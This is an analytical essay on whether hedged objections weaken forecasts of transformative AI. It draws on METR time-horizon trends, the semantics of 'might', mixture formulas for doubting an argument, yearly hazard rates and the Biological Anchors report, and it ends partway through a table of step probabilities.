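# Do Hedged Objections Count Against Forecasts of Transformative AI?

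## The forecasts and the doubts raised against them

A forecast of transformative AI is an estimate of when, if ever, artificial intelligence will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters mostly base these estimates on measured trends in what AI systems can do. Critics often reply that the trend might stop, that progress could slow, or that nobody knows. These are hedged objections, in which the critic claims only that the forecast may be wrong. A supported objection also includes a mechanism, some evidence, or a probability with a date or level attached. Both kinds were common in 2026, often within a single article.

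### What the forecasters are forecasting

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. There Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first gave the rough version, the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and then a more detailed one, because the rough version leaves so much to judgment. Under the detailed version an AI qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

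- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It can do, unaided and for roughly what employees would cost, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

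Transformative AI need not be conscious. It could also lack many human abilities, so the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Forecasters often choose narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses several. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the top human experts at virtually every task. Only the last clearly meets Karnofsky's bar, and only if the system is cheap enough to run. So two people whose "timelines" are years apart may not disagree, because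 they may be forecasting different events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point with a list of things people might be timing, from a particular capability to the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Careful forecasters assign credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, to a range of dates instead of saying flatly that one of these things will happen in a given year. The median of such a distribution is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The tails are the small probabilities that it will happen surprisingly early, or very late or never.

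Forecasts of transformative AI can be modest. Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. In the same post, he called very high uncertainty the only defensible position. A 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten includes a forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, with AGI defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

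In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bolder forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project. All of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. At the low end of that range, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will more likely than not exist no earlier than 2028, if at all. The 2027 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a reader who expects governments to halt AI development could accept the forecast and still not expect a Superhuman AI Researcher that year.

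### Extrapolating a trend: METR's time horizon

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a measured pattern of past growth. For AI, the best-known pattern is growth in the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon shows how difficult a task a model can manage, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR begins with self-contained tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set that METR released in January 2026 has 228 of them. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. (This gets thin at the top: of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, only 5 had a measured human time, and the rest had estimates.) The model then tries each task six times. From the results, as METR's *Task-Completion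 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One can write such a curve as

$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which $p$ is still 0.8.

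In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at sixteen hours, which he read off METR's chart. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. With $h = 16$ and $b = 1$ the formula fits both, since 1/(1 + 4/16) = 0.8. The same curve would predict 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

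People often misread a sixteen-hour horizon. It refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone; when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two days, because the tasks are tidier than most paid work and the human in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project.

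The chart is famous for the growth it shows. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists some of the steps: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

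The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting date. In January 2026 METR put it at 196 days (about seven months) for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's next big revision came on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites it for the current figure, a doubling time of three to four months since 2024.

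That figure looks fairly solid as a description of METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an analysis that treats the human times as exactly known, but allowed for error in them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

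A forecaster also needs a threshold to turn a trend into a date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports Kokotajlo's median guess in April 2026 that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year. If a year is 2,000 working hours, the horizon has to grow 500-fold from the four hours of early 2026, which is about nine doublings. The table gives the resulting dates for three doubling times. The credences are invented to show how such a calculation produces a distribution.

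| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached | Credence in this case | Credence that it has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 months | mid-2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 months | 36 months | early 2029 | 40% | 70% |
| 7 months | 63 months | mid-2031 | 20% | 90% |
| Growth stops first | – | never | 10% | – |

The median date here is early 2029. The choice of doubling time moves the date by three years, while a 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon moves it by only about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

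The threshold is the weakest part, as the forecasters acknowledge. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called it unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They had come to prefer a different input, the measured speedup that AI gives programmers.

### Who expected what in late 2026

Williams calls the view at the fast end the "superintelligence perspective". It holds that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better ones, that this feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards rather than over decades.

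In November 2026 several well-known people in AI safety moved towards the early end of this view, mainly because METR assessed Anthropic's recent progress as roughly twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Mother Jones collected some of the reactions, including one from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He saw a reasonable chance that, six months on, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine called that an outlier, and reported that even in this community most people expected the extreme risks to be a few years away. Mowshowitz's forecast was close to the AI Futures Project's but slightly more cautious. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that others were treating a possibility as the baseline.

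Most people who expected slower change disputed the speed and scale of what would come next, but did not deny that AI was already improving fast. Williams, who leans towards their view, calls it "responsible AI scepticism" and counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those who hold it. He concedes that none of their arguments is conclusive.

Naam makes the case with data from inside the AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The gap concerns AI research, the work on which the fast view depends. But the same kind of data also shows quick growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of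 two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with humans still central to the work.

Both sides can cite METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

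Some of the disagreement is about which evidence to look at. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania says that people like him, who regard AI as a normal technology, prefer market indicators, while those who expect utopia or catastrophe listen to people in the industry.

It is harder to find anyone whose whole position is that the matter cannot be known. Nathan Witkin comes close in *Against the METR graph* when he writes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much of the workforce. But he gives specific reasons, which are that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of human testers is small and biased. His conclusion is also about only one benchmark, so a forecast could still rest on other evidence. The claim that nobody knows appears more often as part of a larger argument than as a separate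 position.

### The hedges themselves

The most familiar of these sentences is "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids", which Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* quotes as a stock talking point and then argues against. A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The slogan doesn't specify when growth will slow or how high the ceiling is.

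Marcus makes another hedged objection near the end of his article on METR's chart, where he writes that "we don't know that the curves will keep going". Most of the article consists of supported objections. He points out that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work, that the chart covers only software tasks, and that added tools such as code interpreters probably contributed a lot to recent gains. The hedged objection does not depend on any of these points.

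Mother Jones, setting out the critics' case, notes that the money and computing power behind recent progress are "not certain to continue". This objection has part of the support it needs, since it names a cause. A critic could supply the rest by saying how much investment would have to fall, by when, and how likely that is.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the distribution in the table, with 70% by early 2029, and a critic replies only that the curves may not continue. Does that reply count against the forecast, and if so, how far should the 70% come down? Is the critic being honest about a future nobody can foresee, or avoiding taking a position? What reasons should the forecaster give for the number, and the critic for the doubt?

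## What "it might not happen" rules out

The "might" in "it might not happen" expresses epistemic possibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, something is epistemically possible if a given body of information does not rule it out. So a critic who says that transformative AI might not arrive by 2029 claims only that what we know does not rule out its arriving later or never.

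"It might not happen" is a very modest claim. A mathematician can truthfully say that an unproved conjecture might be false, even if it is true and could never have been false. Likewise, AI progress could be on a course that nothing will interrupt before 2029, and the critic would still have spoken the truth, because nobody knows that progress is on such a course.

"What we know" is also vague. An outsider may say that a company's next model might be no better than the last, while an engineer who has tested the new model knows that it is better. *Might Made Right* (von Fintel and Gillies, 2011) argues that when someone uses a plain "might", there is often no fact about exactly whose knowledge counts. "Nobody knows" is a bolder claim, because it covers everyone's information, including the engineer's.

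### The argument that the hedge is idle

If the hedge claims so little, perhaps it is no objection at all. The argument runs:

1. The forecaster gives the event a probability below 1.
2. Someone who says "it might not happen" denies only that the event is certain.
3. So the forecast and the hedge are compatible, and the hedge is no objection to the forecast.

In the invented forecast, the forecaster gives a 70% chance that an Automated Coder will exist by early 2029. That leaves a 30% chance that it won't, including a 10% chance that growth stops before one ever exists. A critic who replies "it might not happen by 2029" is repeating the 30% without the number, and one who replies "it might never happen" is doing the same with the 10%. The forecaster can agree with both without changing the forecast.

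*Dynamic semantics for epistemic modality* (Mandelkern, 2025) describes a formal theory of "might" in which a conversation has a set of ways the world could be. In this theory, "it might not happen" is an instruction to check that it doesn't happen in at least one of them. If the check succeeds, the set stays the same, so the sentence rules out no possibilities. The theory has few defenders left, and one of its problems is explaining why a "might" can feel informative.

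The argument applies equally to forecasters. The "could" in the headline of Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 90%. Demis Hassabis, the Google DeepMind chief, made a stronger claim by giving an estimate of two to three years.

Linguists would question premise 2. Del Pinal's *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals* contrasts the traditional view, that anything with a probability above zero might happen, with a rival view that the probability must be significantly above zero. Del Pinal and Waldon found some experimental evidence against the traditional view when they asked people to rate sentences about a second-hand bicycle. People rated "The bike must be from the 60s, but it's possible that it isn't" much higher than the same sentence ending in "but it might not be", which they rated no higher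 than a plain contradiction. So "might not" seems to be stronger than "possibly not".

The argument survives this as long as the threshold is low. Let $x$ be the smallest probability at which we say that something might happen, and $p$ the forecaster's probability for the event. The hedge then contradicts the forecast only if

$1 - p < x$

If $x$ is 5%, the hedge contradicts only forecasts above 95%. It would contradict a 70% forecast only if $x$ were above 30%, but people say that it might rain when the chance is 20%.

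Del Pinal's own proposal keeps the threshold at zero but has speakers assume that things will go roughly as normal. On this account, a critic who says "it might not happen" means that AI could fall short even without a freak event such as an asteroid strike. This rules out forecasts in which only a freak event could make AI fall short. But the forecaster in the example already gives 20% to a doubling time of seven months, which is slow but ordinary, so the critic and the forecaster still agree.

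### Forecasts with no room for doubt

Some forecasters speak with near certainty, and "it might not happen" is a real objection to them. "It's raining and it might not be" sounds like a contradiction. Mandelkern points out that it still sounds like one when we are only asked to suppose it, whereas we can easily suppose that it's raining and we don't know it. So anyone who accepts "it might not happen" has to give up "it will happen".

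Two of the plainest examples come from people who doubt the dramatic forecasts. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens by adding that AGI won't be imminent then either. The post gives more than a dozen reasons, including AI models' very low scores at the time on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people find easy. Those reasons could justify a low probability of AGI by 2030, but not a probability of zero, so "it might happen" is a fair reply to the title. Financial Express' *AI and 2030* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at effectively zero, and "it might happen" is a fair reply to that too.

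AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a bold forecast by Elon Musk as missed. Its heading for the forecast is "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025". A heading that short would leave out any "probably" Musk used, so it is weak evidence of how sure he was.

Even forecasters who say outright that something will happen may not be certain of it. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that people may properly assert whatever they believe, and that belief requires only fairly low credence. Someone who says "it'll rain this afternoon" may put the chance at 75%. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, a critic who answers "AGI will be here by 2029" with "it might not" has corrected the forecaster's wording, but the forecaster may already have put the chance at 70%.

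Readers can also mistake an uncertain forecast for a certain one. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

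Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, is unimpressed by this kind of defence. He compares the forecasters to someone who says he is very unsure when he will die, then names a date in 2073, down to the second. He has a point that a detailed story can make a forecast seem more certain than it is. But a forecast that peaks in 2027 still gives other years some probability, so "it might not happen in 2027" corrects readers who took the peak for a promise and does not contradict the forecasters.

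Lunt makes better use of a hedge elsewhere in the post. The *AI 2027* team had estimated how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher without AI speeding up the work. By his account, they considered four cases and assigned them zero, two, five and five years. Lunt replies that maybe it takes centuries. If those figures have no spread around them, the estimate rules out centuries, so his "maybe" contradicts it. A forecaster who is far from certain about the final event can still be certain about one of the steps because they left out a possibility.

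### What a critic may convey without stating it

People often mean more than their sentences state. The philosopher H. P. Grice called the extra content implicature, and explained much of it by the assumption that speakers try to be truthful, relevant and as informative as the listener needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* retells one of his examples. Someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives, and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveller needs the name of the town, and the speaker would presumably have given it if possible, so the answer conveys that the speaker doesn't know it.

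When a critic answers "70% by early 2029" with "it might not happen", the forecaster has already granted that possibility. The reply would be pointless if the critic meant nothing more, so a listener who assumes that the critic has a point will hear something stronger, such as "there is a serious chance it won't". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Dougherty and Rysiew explain "might" in this way. They hold that our evidence leaves almost everything possible, so a speaker who bothers to mention a possibility suggests that there is a compelling reason to take it seriously.

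There is a limit to how much stronger the reply becomes, though. The critic could have said "it probably won't happen" and didn't, so the listener will infer, as with the South of France, that the critic isn't in a position to say so. The reply then conveys that the chance of failure is large enough to mention, but that the critic can't confidently put it above one half.

That is a substantive claim, and I think most people who use the hedge intend something like it.

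"It might not happen" covers a range of probabilities that includes the forecaster's own. If the forecast gives a 30% chance that transformative AI won't happen, a critic who has 30% in mind agrees with it, and one who has 50% in mind disagrees by 20 points. The forecaster can't tell which number the critic means, and so can't answer the objection.

The inference is also weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Grice's reasoning can yield implicatures that nobody intends, and that it assumes cooperation, which opponents in an argument often don't offer. A speaker can also cancel an implicature. If the Automated Coder arrives on time, the critic can truthfully say "I only said it might not."

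### Four grades of objection

Saying that something might be true can change someone's mind without contradicting them. In an example from Bledin and Rawlins's *Epistemic resistance moves*, one person plans to skip a party and another replies, "Diana might be there." The first person likes Diana and decides to go after all, because the reply drew attention to a possibility they had overlooked. "It might not happen" can hardly do that for a forecaster who has spent months on the question, but mentioning a specific obstacle can, if the forecaster hasn't considered it.

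"Training data may run out" is a common example. The table shows it in four grades, each of which adds to the one above. The figures in the last two rows are invented.

| Grade | What the critic says | What this newly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Training data may run out. | Certainty that the data will last |
| Possibility with a mechanism | Models learn by imitating human writing, so if it runs out, progress will stall near human level. | Progress continuing as before once the data is gone |
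| Mechanism with evidence | The largest training run used half of all usable text, and the amount used doubles every year. | The data lasting until 2029 on present trends |
| Probability with a date | There is a 60% chance that a data shortage will prevent an Automated Coder until at least 2030. | Any forecast above 40% for an Automated Coder by early 2029 |

An objection that names a mechanism can weaken the case for a forecast even if it gives no probability. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates Abram, who gives about a 50% chance to AI that rapidly improves itself by 2029. Abram argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models depend on human-produced data. Abram conceded that this invalidated the argument as he had written it.

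Abram could also reply because Tsvi had described how the stall would come about, rather than saying only that "progress might stop". Abram argued that training a model on human ratings of its answers raises the ceiling from what people can write to what they can recognise as good. On tasks with answers that a computer can check, a model can generate its own training examples, which raises the ceiling again. Astral Codex Ten likewise notes that researchers keep finding ways past data walls, and asks how long they can continue.

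Evidence of a data shortage also bears on when it would arrive, and a late date can defeat the objection. Suppose there are 200 trillion tokens of usable text (a token is a word or part of one), and the largest training run in late 2026 used 100 trillion. If use doubles every year, a single run will need all of the text by late 2027. With 3,200 trillion tokens, that wouldn't happen until late 2031, too late to matter to a forecast for early 2029. The critic also needs evidence about possible workarounds, for instance that models gain much less from examples they generate themselves. Without it, the critic has shown only that one input to training is getting scarce.

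Only the last grade contradicts the 70% forecast. If there is a 60% chance that a shortage will prevent an Automated Coder until 2030, the chance that one arrives by early 2029 is at most 40%. If the critic had said 20%, that chance could be as high as 80%, which is consistent with the forecast. The critic and the forecaster might then agree, since the forecaster's 30% for a later date or never may already include the shortage.

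A critic could also skip the middle grades and simply state "40% by early 2029". That contradicts the forecast as directly as anything in the table, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 40% to 70%.

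## How far a doubt should lower a forecast

Many critics attack a forecaster's reasoning without saying how likely the event is. Suppose a critic sees a 40% chance that the argument behind a 70% forecast is wrong. The event could still happen even if the argument is wrong, so this doubt isn't a reason to discard the forecast or cut it by 40%.

### The mixture formula

The calculation needed here comes from research on catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, looked at safety reports that put a tiny probability on a disaster, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A figure like that holds only if the argument for it is sound. To drop the assumption, a reader needs two more numbers, the chance that the argument is sound and the chance of the event if it isn't:

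$P(E) = P(S) \times P(E \mid S) + P(\neg S) \times P(E \mid \neg S)$

$E$ is the event, and $S$ means that the argument is sound. The last factor, the fallback probability, is the probability one would give the event if the argument turned out to be unsound.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader's overall estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist who spoke of odds below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, since the chance of a mistake in that estimate is far larger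 than $10^{-40}$.

Ord and colleagues thought the correction hardly mattered for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That's right if the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. Arguments about what AI will do in 2029 are much more likely to be flawed, so the correction can be large.

Take the invented forecast of a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by early 2029. It already allows for slow doubling times and for growth stopping early. It doesn't allow for the whole approach being misconceived, for instance because no time horizon, however long, would make an AI good enough to replace a company's programmers. Suppose the approach has a 60% chance of being sound, and the event has a 20% chance of happening by then anyway. The forecast becomes

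$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50$

If the chance of soundness drops by another ten points, to 50%, the forecast drops to 45%. Ten points of extra doubt cost only five. The reason is easier to see with the formula rearranged, with $s$ for the chance of soundness, $p$ for the forecast if the argument is sound and $f$ for the fallback:

$P(E) = f + s(p - f)$

Lowering $s$ by one percentage point lowers the forecast by $p - f$ points, which here is half a point. Even if a critic is certain that the argument is worthless, the forecast only falls to the fallback of 20%. To justify a lower forecast, the critic has to argue that the fallback is too high.

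The table starts from the same 70% and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Forecast if fallback is 5% | Forecast if fallback is 20% | Forecast if fallback is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| 60% | 44% | 50% | 76% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 79% |
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 85% |

In the last column, doubt raises the forecast. That can happen if the argument's most likely flaw, such as ignoring how AI speeds up AI research, made the forecast too low. It happens more often with low forecasts. If an argument gives the event a 10% chance and the fallback is 30%, the forecast is 18% when the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and 20% when that chance falls to 50%.

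The fallback, meaning the probability to use if the argument fails, depends on which flaw the doubter has in mind, and someone who says only "your argument may be wrong" hasn't named one. People who make that reply often seem to assume a fallback near zero, as if the event could not happen any other way. Choosing a fallback for a trend that nobody understands is hard, but the right choice is rarely zero.

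The 60% was a guess too. Ord and colleagues suggest building such a number from three parts: the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct. A time-horizon forecast might get 80% for the theory that AI ability grows along a steady trend, 75% for a model with a one-year threshold, and 99% for the arithmetic, which multiply to 59%. Arithmetic goes wrong more often than one might expect. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies implying dose errors in 1–2% of drug administrations, and audits that found error rates of around 88% in working spreadsheets. For AI forecasts, though, the theory and the model are much bigger worries than the arithmetic.

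### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the usual way. If a wall looks red, that's a reason to think it is red. A receipt for white paint would rebut that conclusion. Learning that the room is lit only by red light would undercut the reason, but the wall could still be red, since red walls look red in red light too.

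An undercutting objection lowers the chance that the argument is sound but doesn't change the fallback. Naam's comparison of METR's benchmark with work inside the AI companies is mainly of this type. If the benchmark is a poor guide to real research, a forecast that relies on it loses support, but that doesn't show that an Automated Coder won't arrive. Rebutting evidence bears on the event itself, so it can lower both the forecast if the argument is sound and the fallback. Suppose governments agree to ban large training runs, and this cuts the first from 70% to 30% and the second from 20% to 5%. With a 60% chance of soundness, the overall forecast falls from 50% to 20%. An undercutting objection could lower it that far only by reducing the chance of soundness to zero.

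How far an undercutting objection should lower a forecast also depends on what other evidence the forecaster has. Philosophers debate a related question. Scott Sturgeon holds that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a belief about what the original belief was based on, while Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, defends Pollock's account against him. Whoever is right about belief in general, a forecaster needs to know what a forecast rests on to work out how far to lower it. Since the AI Futures Project now prefers programmer speedups to time horizons, a flaw in METR's tasks should weaken its forecast less than it once would have.

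Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument shrinks the chance of having no sound argument at all. Suppose the forecaster has two, either of which would justify 70%, with a 60% chance that the first is sound and a 50% chance for the second. Both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the forecast is

$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$

Ten more points of doubt about the first argument now lower the forecast by only 2.5 points. This calculation favors the forecaster because it treats the arguments as independent, and real arguments seldom are. Time horizons and programmer speedups both concern coding, so both would be weaker evidence if coding turned out to be a poor guide to the rest of AI research.

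### The chance of stopping in any one year

"Progress may stop" is a claim about the event, so it would rebut the forecast if it came with a rate. One way to supply one is a yearly hazard $h$, the chance that progress stops during a year if it has lasted until then. The chance that it is still going after $n$ years is

$(1 - h)^n$

In the invented forecast, the chances of 30%, 40% and 20% for doubling times of three, four and seven months become 33%, 44% and 22% once the 10% for growth stopping is taken out. With a hazard of 10% a year instead, the chance of an Automated Coder by early 2029 is

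$0.333 \times 0.9^{2.25} + 0.444 \times 0.9^{3} = 0.59$

because the two faster cases need 27 and 36 months of growth. The same sum for three hazards gives these results:

| Chance of stopping each year | Progress still running after five years | Automated Coder by early 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 68% |
| 10% | 59% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% | 43% |

A critic who thinks AI progress has a 10% chance of stopping for good each year should therefore lower the 70% forecast by 11 percentage points. Lowering it to 50% would require an annual chance of about 15%.

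A hazard should also lower a forecast more when the forecast date is further away. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, start from the median estimate of six superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), who gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 3% a year, which adds up to 9% over three years, 26% over ten and 36% over fifteen. The risk of war should therefore lower a forecast of transformative AI in 2029 much less than a forecast of it in 2042.

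The size of the adjustment also depends on whether a stop is permanent. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that forecasters assume there won't be a third "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those of earlier decades. The commenter said another winter could add decades or centuries to any timeline. The answer was that if investors fled, Google would probably hire its rivals' researchers, buy their data centres cheaply and continue a year or two behind schedule. Another commenter replied that nobody would then build the factories that make the chips, so the amount of new computing power each year would stop growing.

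That disagreement affects later dates much more than near ones. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, but progress stops at most once, and only for two years. The chance of an Automated Coder by early 2029 is still 59%, since a pause before then is enough to miss the date. By early 2031 it is 78%, against 59% if every stop is permanent. A critic who says "progress may stop" should therefore say how likely a stop is each year and roughly how long it would last.

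### Biological Anchors and the direction of error

A doubter can correctly judge that a forecast is wrong and still adjust it in the wrong direction. The best example is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called the report's method the biggest influence on his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's views.

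According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain does, and then the enormous amount needed to train a neural network that does as much. She took a weighted average over several such comparisons, including one with all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, and worked out when a developer could afford that much computation. The middle of the resulting range fell in the 2050s.

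The forecast depended heavily on the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power available for training multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress (finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares Cotra's figures with data collected by the research group Epoch. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year and it turned out to be about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she expected.

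Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, which found that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition program halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a gain of nearly 70% a year. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow, well-defined task, so she lowered the figure. Later research suggested that it would be faster, because researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks but plenty remain at the frontier. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

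The review puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. By a rough calculation, that would take 22 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth a year, and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. If Cotra had instead misjudged the computation required by a factor of ten, the date would have moved by one or two years. In 2025, John Crox did a fuller recalculation using Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Epoch's figures changed its median from 2043 to 2030.

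No one can yet check these dates against the arrival of AGI, but the growth rate has been measured, and the error in it made the forecast too late. A critic who replied in 2020 that the model might well be wrong would have been correct, but a reader who therefore expected AGI even later than the 2050s would have moved away from the corrected estimate.

A reader in 2020 could have treated the growth rate as uncertain, and equally likely to be twofold, 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year. The factor of a trillion would then take until about 2060, 2042 or 2032. The middle date doesn't change, but the chance of AGI by 2035 rises from zero to one third, and the chance by 2050 falls from certainty to two thirds. Doubt about a model lowers the chance of AGI by dates later than the model's own, and raises it for earlier dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, criticised the report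 for using single values instead of distributions. Cotra ended up giving less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now typical.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave a less flattering account of the error, suggesting that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. The reply was that she had found only one usable study, and that even rounding its figure up would have given too late a date. But the commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. So she could have reached an earlier date. It is hard to settle which account is right, but the error made the forecast too cautious in either case.

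### Ten doubts multiplied together

Some critics list everything that has to go right for transformative AI to arrive, give each item a probability and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this most thoroughly, in an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They took AI seriously. Sanders was working at OpenAI, and they both expected astonishing progress by 2043. But they set a high bar for transformative AI, which by then had to be doing nearly all valuable work, at scale, for no more than a human would cost, which they took to be $25 an hour.

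They divided this into ten steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knew how, and even driving and radiology had resisted automation |
| Train AI faster than people learn | 40% | People learn skilled jobs through decades of trial and error |
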